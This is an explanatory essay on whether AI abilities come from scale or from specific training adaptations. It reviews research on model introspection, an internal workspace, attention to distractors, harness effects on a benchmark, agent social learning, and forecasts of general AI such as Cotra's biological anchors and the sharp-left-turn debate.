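GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and answered 22% of all the questions correctly. If o4-mini had declined as many at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly. GPT-5-thinking-mini was therefore probably declining mainly the questions it would have got wrong, though it might also have known more. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so we can't rule out a contribution from scale, but training can directly reward guessing or declining.

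Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the tests in which monkeys can decline a difficult trial. In one game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy it knew. In another, the experimenter told the model that its earlier answer was wrong but hid that answer, so the model had to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs that they could judge their own confidence and predict their own answers, though the effects were modest. Models of similar capability also differed, so Ackerman suspected that training after pretraining plays a part.

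The objection to the monkey experiments applies here too, because a model may decline to answer a question that looks hard without using any information about itself. Models also do worse on more demanding tests. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes a study of 16 models from eight laboratories in which the models failed to predict how they would do on tasks that combined several skills. Some had signals that tracked their own reliability but didn't use them when choosing what to do. Upreti and colleagues therefore want developers to add a separate monitor that watches an agent's progress and can intervene, which they say current agent software usually lacks.

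### Why fluent talk about oneself is not evidence

Language models readily describe their own thinking. But their training text is full of people doing the same, so a model could produce a convincing description without access to its own internal processes. Anthropic's researchers found an example in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

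To get around this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a known concept to the model's internal activity and checked whether the model could report it. To find the pattern for a word like "bread", he recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during a new conversation, where the prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model noticed one. An answer counted only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word itself, since a model that had already written the word could have inferred the answer from its own text.

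Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. They never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and guessing can't explain the successes. Injecting the same patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. But most injections went undetected, and the experiment can't verify the details that models add about how a thought "feels".

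Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections but named the right concept in no more than 14%. Its wrong answers were "apple" 75% of the time. If the model could read the injected concept, its wrong answers should at least be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was. They compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people sense something about their own processing and make up the explanation afterwards.

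But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the more convincing layers, an injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At that layer, Qwen still said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought than when asked either of these other questions. Some detection therefore remains after allowing for a tendency to say yes, but less than the raw figures suggest.

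### Training, not size, made models notice

In Lindsey's tests, the most capable models, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but among the others, success didn't follow capability closely. Models that had received only pretraining couldn't do the task at all.

Comparing stages of training within one model removes size from the comparison. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did this with OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The pretrained model couldn't tell injected trials from normal ones, and neither could a version trained to imitate good answers. The ability appeared after preference training, which gives the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes it favour the better one. Further experiments started from the imitation-trained version and used a small sample of training examples:

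| Extra training given to the same 32-billion-parameter model | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Imitate the better answers | −13.5 points |
| Prefer the better answer to the worse one | +14.4 points |
| Same, with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The parameter count and the source of the examples stayed the same, so this is one of the clearest cases the field has of an ability coming from a training method. Preference training on any one subject area produced some detection, so the subject of the examples mattered little.

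Preference training also seems to hide some of the introspective ability it creates. Developers teach models to refuse certain requests, and models often also learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal direction responsible for refusals from another model, Gemma3-27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The model still named the right concept in only 24% of trials. A low score on an introspection test can therefore reflect what a model has learned to say about itself, so comparing models of different sizes is risky unless they had similar training.

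### A workspace nobody designed

Models never have to spot an injected thought in normal use. Anthropic reported a broader result in July 2026, summarised in *A global workspace in language models*. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal patterns that make a model more likely, on average across a thousand texts, to produce a given word now or later. These patterns let them list the words a model was ready to use at any moment, including words it never wrote.

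For example, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, the expected new answer ranked first after such swaps 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

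The patterns matter for some tasks and not others. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active patterns brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but left multiple-choice exam scores almost unchanged. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then didn't have to hold that working in the workspace.

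This division resembles the one that global workspace theory describes in the human mind, where most processing is automatic and a small amount of information becomes available to all parts of the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which they wrote at Anthropic's invitation (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They stress that nobody built the division into the model and that it arose in training because it was useful.

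The model's capacity also appears to be limited. About 25 word patterns are active at a time, but many describe the same thing, and later analyses found around six separate ideas. Most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Asking a model to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic moderately worsened its performance. Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between the model and the brain. For instance, loops between regions keep the brain's workspace active, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token.

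This result gives Cantlon and Piantadosi some support. The pretrained model already had a workspace, so a general learning rule and enough resources produced something that does part of what working memory does. But the transformer's design helped. Every layer reads from and writes to a common channel, which makes it easy to pass information between parts of the network. The same thing may have been much harder to evolve in a brain. The study also didn't look for the smallest model that has a workspace, so we can't say that a workspace appears at a certain scale.

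Signs of self-monitoring came mostly from training after pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the workspace anyway, in both the pretrained model and the version trained as an assistant. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of the assistant's trials, compared with 17% of the pretrained model's, and "damn" appeared in 82%, compared with 30%. The assistant may have been detecting its failure to suppress the thought, but Gurnee and colleagues are tentative about this because the words could also be a response to the instruction itself.

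The method can only find ideas that have a one-token name. The main results come from Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect, but readings from open models are public, so other researchers can at least test the method on those models.

### A transformer's attention is not attention control

Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which sounds as if it should settle whether they can control what they attend to. When the model processes a token, the mechanism gives each available token a score for how relevant it seems and turns the scores into weights:

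w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The model mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so every irrelevant token gets a small share of the total weight.

If one token matters and its score is 5 points higher than every distractor's, it gets 60% of the attention weight with 100 distractors, 13% with 1,000 and 1.5% with 10,000. To keep its 60% when the number of distractors grows tenfold, its lead has to grow by 2.3 points. A real model has many attention mechanisms and can learn to give relevant tokens large leads. The formula therefore doesn't impose a fixed limit, but it shows why ignoring distractors gets harder as the input gets longer.

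Attention control is an ability of the whole system. The attention mechanism can support it only if the model has learned in training to give high scores to information the task needs, not just to words that usually appear together in text.

### Distractors, habits and long inputs

Most controlled tests of attention control used models that are now several years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The tests are more useful for showing what raised or lowered scores.

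Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems that OpenAI's models could already solve. With standard prompts, the models still solved no more than 18% of the problems consistently across all kinds of irrelevant sentence. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added details that sounded relevant, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, but by only 17.5 for o1-preview, an early version of o1. This suggests reasoning training helped, though the models differed in other ways too.

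Having a model remove irrelevant material before it answers also helps. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters rewrite each problem without its irrelevant parts and then answer the rewritten version. Accuracy on maths problems with distracting sentences rose from 51.7% to 61.3%. The model could evidently recognise some of the irrelevant material when that was its only task, but this material still affected its answers when it had to filter and solve the problem in one step.

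Increasing a model's size alone can make it harder for the model to suppress a habit. McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. One task is to write a quotation that ends with the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The right answer is "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had memorised more well-known phrases. The corresponding test for people is the Stroop task, in which they have to name the ink colour when the word RED is printed in blue. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested still larger models on 11 inverse scaling tasks. On six of them, performance fell with size at first and then recovered, while on four it kept falling over the range tested. Scale strengthens both the habit and the ability to follow the instruction, and either can determine the model's answer.

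Gurnee and colleagues found a more consistent effect of size. They asked models to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruit while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" appeared in the workspace although the model wrote only about the painting, and the right concept tended to appear more often in larger models. Like people trying not to think of a white bear, models had trouble ignoring a concept when told to. It appeared less often than when they were told to concentrate on it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned.

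How well a model uses a long input can depend on where the relevant information is. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model was right 76% of the time when that document came first, 63% when it came last, and 54% when it was in the middle. It was right 56% of the time without any documents, so it did no better with the answer in the middle than with no documents at all. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but Upreti and colleagues cite evidence that the length they can use well is still much shorter than the advertised one. Upreti and colleagues also describe a travel-planning test with up to 15 messages from the user and more than 150 uses of tools, where models succeeded at most 50% of the time on the easier part and less than 10% on the hardest. Models could fail such a test because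 of poor planning or memory as well as poor attention control, and the overall score doesn't distinguish these causes.

### 62.7% or 99.9%?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games in which players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. They score higher for reaching the goal in fewer moves. People can solve every game. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and prompts. With a different harness, it scored 99.9% on the same day.

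The foundation compares models using the standard harness, which treats models from every company alike. The other harness uses context-management features designed by OpenAI, which control what stays in the model's input as a task goes on and what is shortened or dropped. Astra's parameters were the same with both harnesses, but it fell 37.3 points short of a perfect score with the standard one and 0.1 points short with the other.

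The gap could reflect a missing ability. A long game leaves a record of many moves and screens, most of which soon stop being useful. If a model can't pick out what still matters, and the software does this instead, then OpenAI's engineers have supplied part of its attention control. But the gap could also be mostly due to the test setup. OpenAI may have trained Astra to work with OpenAI's own features, in which case the standard harness handicaps it, much as losing her notes after every question would handicap a student.

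We can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right. But Astra had to learn the rules of unfamiliar games and did so fairly well without OpenAI's features, so the better harness doesn't explain all of its performance. To find out, researchers could give Astra a plain file for notes and let it decide what to write there. If its score rose to nearly 100%, the model could choose what to remember and had only lacked somewhere to keep it. If the score stayed near 63%, the model would need OpenAI's software to make that choice. Researchers could also run an older model with the same features to measure how much they help a weaker player.

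Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, partly because outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it, called its harness. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They want models and people to have the same tools when the two are compared. That is hard to arrange for ARC-AGI-3, because human players' brains manage context automatically, remembering the last few moves and what the player was trying to do.

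So the higher score is a reasonable measure of what the system can do, and the lower one is a better measure of what the model can do with little help. Context management counts as an adaptation here only if larger or better-trained models would still need it, and they may not. The best verified score was 0.5% in March 2026, and Astra's 62.7% without OpenAI's features accounts for most of the rise since then. We can't tell how much of that rise came from scale and how much from training, because the models differed in both.

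### Are language models learners or libraries?

Most of the information in language models comes from people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should compare the models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies rather than with individual minds. Like these, language models let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a language model is more like a library that people learn from than like one of the learners.

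Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested one implication, that models should be better at passing on known uses of objects than at finding new ones. They asked children, adults and GPT models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a choice of objects such as a ruler and a teapot. The ruler is more closely associated with the compass, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults 96% and GPT-4 76%. The earlier GPT models did worse than GPT-4, so the gap was already shrinking as models improved. The result is therefore weak evidence for a permanent difference between systems that pass on knowledge and those that learn for themselves.

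Pretraining is also a kind of social learning, because a model that predicts a writer's next word is learning to do what the writer did. Unlike people, who choose whom to copy, a model in pretraining learns from whatever text its developers give it. Developers filter the data or include some sources more often than others, so although the model's knowledge came with scale, some of the good judgement about sources came from them.

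Models can also learn from one another. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, described earlier, gained much more from R1's written solutions than from its own reward training. Human students, too, often learn better from worked examples than from trial and error. But DeepSeek's engineers, not the smaller model, chose the teacher, collected the solutions and ran the training.

### Agents that learn to watch an expert

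Experiments with simpler agents come closer to testing what makes a learner pay attention to others. Ndousse and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reward in environments where experts were also moving around. With ordinary reward training, the agents mostly failed to learn from the experts. They began learning from them when the researchers changed the training environment and also had the agents predict what they would see next. These agents could then use cues from an expert in a new environment, and they learned skills that agents trained alone did not.

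Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind taught agents to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D landscape. An expert that knew the order was sometimes present. The trained agents followed it in landscapes they had never seen, and continued on the correct route after it left, without having learned from any human data. The researchers looked for the smallest set of ingredients that would produce this, and besides a neural network and an expert to learn from, they listed:

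- a memory that lets the agent recall the route;
- an expert that disappears from time to time during training, so that following it isn't enough;
- an extra training goal that makes the agent keep track of where the expert is;
- a training program that keeps varying the landscapes and adjusts their difficulty.

Memory depends partly on scale, but the others are changes to what the agent experiences or what its training rewards. The goal of tracking the expert does for these agents roughly what an inherited tendency to watch faces and listen to voices might do for a baby. These are small agents in artificial worlds, so the results show that such adaptations can produce social learning, but not that a much larger agent would need them.

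Language models don't need special training to use advice, because they can read it in their prompts. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used this ability to study how a culture might develop among models. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which they could give away resources, and the recipient got twice the amount given. After each generation, the most successful half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over ten generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. The two models were roughly similar in capability, so the difference is more likely due to training than to scale. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

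The agents in that experiment improved a shared strategy over generations, which is a simple form of cumulative culture. But the researchers' program selected the surviving agents and gave their strategies to the newcomers. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from their input, and say that a truly adaptable system should retain new skills over time. Without software to save what one agent finds and show it to the next, each agent would start with only what it learned in training.

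Knowledge can be lost when models are trained on text written by other models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on human text, trained the next on text written by the first, and continued the chain. Each generation lost some of the original variety, beginning with the rarest material. Keeping a tenth of the human text in each round made the loss much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models also avoid the decline if each generation's text is added to the existing collection instead of replacing it. A chain of models can therefore preserve what it has if the earlier text is kept, but gaining new knowledge takes something more, such as a way to check which new solutions are right.

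## What does the answer imply for forecasts of general AI?

Forecasters can't extrapolate discoveries, but they can extrapolate compute fairly well because chips, data centres and budgets grow at measurable rates. A forecast of general AI, meaning a system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled person, therefore depends on whether scale is enough or some adaptation is still missing.

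### One forecast under three assumptions

Suppose, for illustration, that general AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently training methods use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the recent growth of effective compute at about 10.7-fold a year. Each year, developers use about 3.6 times as much compute, and better methods make each unit about three times as effective.

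If scale is enough, general AI arrives when effective compute has grown 10,000-fold:

years = log(10,000) / log(10.7) = 3.9

If an adaptation is missing, enough compute will still be available after 3.9 years, but general AI won't be possible until researchers discover the adaptation. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering it each year. The chance that they discover it within n years is then 1 − 0.95^n, which reaches 50% after about 13.5 years.

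The third possibility is that adaptations are easy to add once there is enough scale, as reasoning training seems to have been. Suppose three are missing, and researchers can find them only after effective compute has grown 100-fold, 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold respectively. If each then takes a year to work out, they arrive after 2.9, 3.9 and 4.9 years. General AI comes only a year later than if scale alone were enough, but progress comes in steps and may seem to stall between them.

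| Illustration: years until general AI | Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year | It grows 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scale is enough | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| One adaptation is missing, with a 5% chance of discovery each year | 13.5 (median) | 13.5 (median) |
| Three adaptations, each found a year after compute allows it | 4.9 | 8.2 |

Faster growth in compute brings the date forward in the first and third cases but not in the second. Only the growth rates come from data. If general AI needed 100,000 times the compute instead of 10,000, the date in the first case would be only a year later at the faster growth rate. Doubling the yearly chance of discovery to 10% would cut the wait in the second case from 13.5 years to 6.6.

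At the faster growth rate, someone who thought the three cases equally likely would give general AI a 74% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance within ten. The inputs are invented, so the percentages are too, but the pattern is realistic. If general AI doesn't arrive soon after the compute becomes available, it may not arrive for a long time.

Even the first case involves a lot of invention. Over 3.9 years, extra compute would multiply effective compute by about 145, and better methods would multiply it by about another 70. Like the scaling law, a forecast based on effective compute treats each better method only as a way to save compute, so it assumes that no adaptation is essential.

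### How much compute does a brain use?

A forecast needs an estimate of the compute that general AI requires. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) looked for one in neuroscience and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

Carlsmith's main method starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, then matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

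Ten graphics chips costing about $10,000 each could already perform 10^15 FLOP per second in 2020. Carlsmith warned that this didn't mean AI would soon match people. Computers also need enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to create. Training a system also takes far more compute than running it.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used his work in a 2020 draft report to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described it as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast.

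Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six estimates of what "training" a brain might mean. Epoch AI summarises them, with the weight she gave each:

| Anchor | Typical compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
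| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change to it helped. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that runs a company might wait years. For the brain-sized networks, the total is

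FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from there to about 12 days, and the long one from there to about 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in her model.

The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into the numbers. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second over 32 years comes to only about 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, was trained with 2.5 times that and didn't transform the economy. Cotra's estimate was much higher, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones.

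The evolution anchor also covers the possibility that scale alone isn't enough. If human intelligence needed special adaptations, developers could in principle find them as evolution did, by trying enormous numbers of designs. Under this anchor, discovering an adaptation just takes a very large amount of compute, estimated by assuming that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a tiny worm.

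Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that training methods would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median.

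### How has Cotra's forecast fared?

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she badly underestimated progress in training methods. She had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while later data suggest about 200%. Her main source was a single study of image classifiers, and she had said that she had researched this part of the model least. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. If it grew 10.7-fold a year instead, developers would have about 230 times as much after five years as she expected.

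Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. With the newer growth rates, it gives 2030.

Cotra's estimate for training methods was wrong, but we don't yet know whether her date of 2050 was too late. General AI hasn't arrived, and Astral Codex Ten judges the forecast mostly against what people now expect. Her definition is also stricter than most, because it requires AI to make the economy grow ten times as fast. An AI system could do most office work as well as a person and still not meet it, since factories, laws and clinical trials take time.

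Another weakness of the comparison with brains is that forecasts based on brain size could come out too late. In a comment on Cotra's update, a reader points out that an animal can't easily get more data, since that would take a longer life or faster neurons. Brains may therefore be much larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. By the 20-to-1 rule for language models, a network with 10^14 parameters should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens, or about two million for every second of a 32-year life. A much smaller model with more data might match a person.

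In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method. Anchors that range from 10^28 to 10^41 can't identify a year, but they can suggest which dates would be surprisingly early or late. Newer forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain. The forecasting group AI Futures originally estimated the effective compute needed to automate programming from the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier.

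### Cannell's model: ability follows training compute

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a simpler model in 2022. He argued that the ability of the best systems, brains included, is roughly proportional to

P = C × T

C is the computation a system does per step and T is the number of steps it learns for. A honeybee's brain has about 10^9 synapses that can each fire 100 times a second, and the bee matures in about 10^6 seconds, so P is 10^17. Cannell estimated P at 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a person. Ravens have only about twice as many neurons as cats, and much of the difference in P comes from ravens taking about five times as long to mature.

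Cannell thought that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in size and learning time, and that language then let each person learn from earlier generations. He predicted AI about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of general AI by 2032. He accepted that this might take new algorithms but expected researchers to find them quickly, because he thought ideas were much easier to come by than hardware.

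Training compute reached Cannell's estimate for a person on schedule or a little early. GPT-4 (2023) used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice that estimate, and GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much as GPT-4. Both fell short of doing nearly everything a skilled person can. Cannell's prediction hasn't failed, since its window runs to 2032 and his estimate for the brain could be off by a factor of ten. But if P were the main thing that mattered, GPT-4.5 should have been far closer to general AI than it was.

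The evidence for the model is also weaker than it looks. Cannell picked 17 brains, parts of brains and AI systems and ranked them by judgement, so the model's fit to them isn't a statistical test. His table includes the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which performed about 5,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in his model and learned nothing. Compute only helps when a good learning method uses it, so the question remains whether today's methods are good enough.

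### Will AI repeat the human jump?

A forecaster could get the date of general AI right and still be wrong about how suddenly its abilities will arrive. Our ancestors' brains grew over two million years, but people went from the first farms to particle accelerators in about 12,000 years. Some AI safety researchers expect AI to make a similar leap, which they call a "sharp left turn".

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the human leap had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. When an animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the species' genes. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Pope estimates that if culture lets people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, knowledge would still build up about 100,000 times as fast as it could through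 genes.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They use most of a model's compute on one long training run, rather than on billions of short runs whose results are deleted. They do train each new model from scratch, but with so much more compute than the last that reusing what the old model learned would help far less than culture helped people. Pope concludes that culture was a one-time gain and that AI has no similar gain to come.

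Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody knows what caused the human leap. Animals could already pass on what they learned, for example by letting their young watch them. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees the same thing done. If copying was already possible and so valuable, it is odd that animals hadn't evolved to do more of it.

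Kulveit suggests that culture may have started a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread and improve once each reaches more than one new person on average. The missing piece could have been tiny. He imagines a world where an animal can cast a useful spell by repeating a particular 128-bit string. A species could have plenty of capacity to copy the string and still lack it, and its abilities would jump when it found the string.

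The monkey neurons are weaker evidence than Kulveit suggests. The finger-movement experiments described earlier show that training can reverse this kind of response, so it may come from learning rather than from a channel that evolved for copying. But his main objection holds. Pope's argument depends on knowing why humans leapt ahead, and the evidence on culture and brain growth is inconclusive. The same uncertainty weakens the case for a sharp left turn, since we can't expect AI to repeat a process we don't understand.

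Pope also thinks AI could improve quickly for other reasons. It might speed up AI research, or collect its own training data faster than scientists can. He expects each of these to produce a smaller jump than culture did.

### Could many fast chimpanzees match one scientist?

Cannell agrees with Pope that culture was a one-time change. He expects speed to be the biggest advantage of digital minds, and thinks a developer may do better by running a smaller model faster than by building a giant one.

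One critic asked Cannell to compare a human scientist with many chimpanzees working together at enormous speed. The scientist would obviously win, so the critic asked why one mind three times the size of a human's couldn't beat many fast human-sized minds. Cannell answered that people gained language, which changed how much they could learn from others. He expected a still larger brain to bring new skills and more wisdom, but saw no reason to think that size alone would bring another change as important as language.

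A chimpanzee with a one-in-a-million chance of making a scientific discovery would probably make one within a few million attempts, but extra attempts don't help if its chance is zero. So if some problems are completely beyond human-sized minds, a forecast should track the size of the best model. If those problems are just very unlikely to be solved on any one attempt, the number and speed of copies matter too. We can't tell from this thought experiment which kind of problem remains, or whether chimpanzees fail because their brains are small or because they lack an adaptation for language.

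### Sutskever's graph of brains and bodies

In a talk in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed a graph of brain mass against body mass for many mammals, on logarithmic scales. Most species lie near one straight line, but human ancestors and their relatives lie on a steeper one. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he took this as a hint that AI may also need to find a new way of scaling.

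On such a graph, the slope is the exponent a in

brain mass = k × (body mass)^a

Across mammals, brain mass scales with body mass to the power of about 0.75, so a species with twice the body mass has a brain about 1.7 times as heavy. From early australopithecines to modern humans, brains tripled while bodies grew from very roughly 35 to 60 kilograms. That gives an exponent of about 2, which means that brain mass would quadruple if body mass doubled.

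The graph shows that evolution can change a scaling rule that holds across most mammals. But that rule relates brain size to body size and doesn't describe how much ability an animal gets from its brain. The human brain has about as many neurons as the primate trend predicts, and among primates absolute brain size predicts test results better than brain size relative to the body. A supporter of scale could read the steeper line as evolution just making brains bigger.

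Nukta's *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says* also quotes Sutskever as saying in the talk that compute is growing but data isn't, "because we have but one internet". This is a much better reason to expect pretraining to slow down than his argument about brains. It doesn't show that every kind of scaling will slow down, because reasoning training can keep using compute without more human text.

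### What would it take to learn on the job?

Many people who doubt that scaling is enough point out that a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't retain what it is taught after deployment. Kulveit suggests testing this by teaching GPT-4 something new, then asking about it in a new chat. GPT-4 would not remember it, as a person would.

The obvious fix is to keep training the model on what it encounters, but this tends to erase older skills when the new examples are narrow, because the same parameters store old and new skills. Psychologists described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Brains seem to reduce it by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and transferring them gradually to the cortex, mixed with older memories.

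Developers can work around the problem by giving a model a long input, letting it keep notes, or including records of its work in the next model's training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that notes aren't enough. He compared them to saxophone lessons in which no student learns to play, however good the notes are, because each student plays only once before the teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the instructions to the next beginner.

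That is persuasive for physical skills but less so for office work, where much of what a new employee learns can be written down. If longer inputs and better notes are enough for an AI agent to learn on the job, that ability will come with scale and better harnesses. If the model's parameters have to change, it may take a new training method. To find out, researchers could give an AI agent and a new employee the same job for three months and measure how much each improves.

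A solution could produce a jump of the kind Pope thinks is unlikely. A person can pass on only a little of what she knows, and slowly. If developers found a way to merge the changes to each copy, thousands of copies of one model could work in different jobs and combine what they learned. That would prevent much of the loss of knowledge that human culture only partly overcame.

People and chimpanzees both keep learning throughout their lives, so this ability can't explain why people are smarter. Even if people were smarter than apes only because they have larger brains, an AI system might therefore still lack something that every mammal has.

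### Who doubts scaling, and who doubts that general AI is near?

Ilya Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In that interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, 2025). He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He later clarified that scaling will keep improving models but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Even so, he told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person might be 5 to 20 years away.

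Richard Sutton thinks language models lack a goal in the world and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel's mind, we would be most of the way to understanding a human one, so in his view the missing adaptation is much older than humans.

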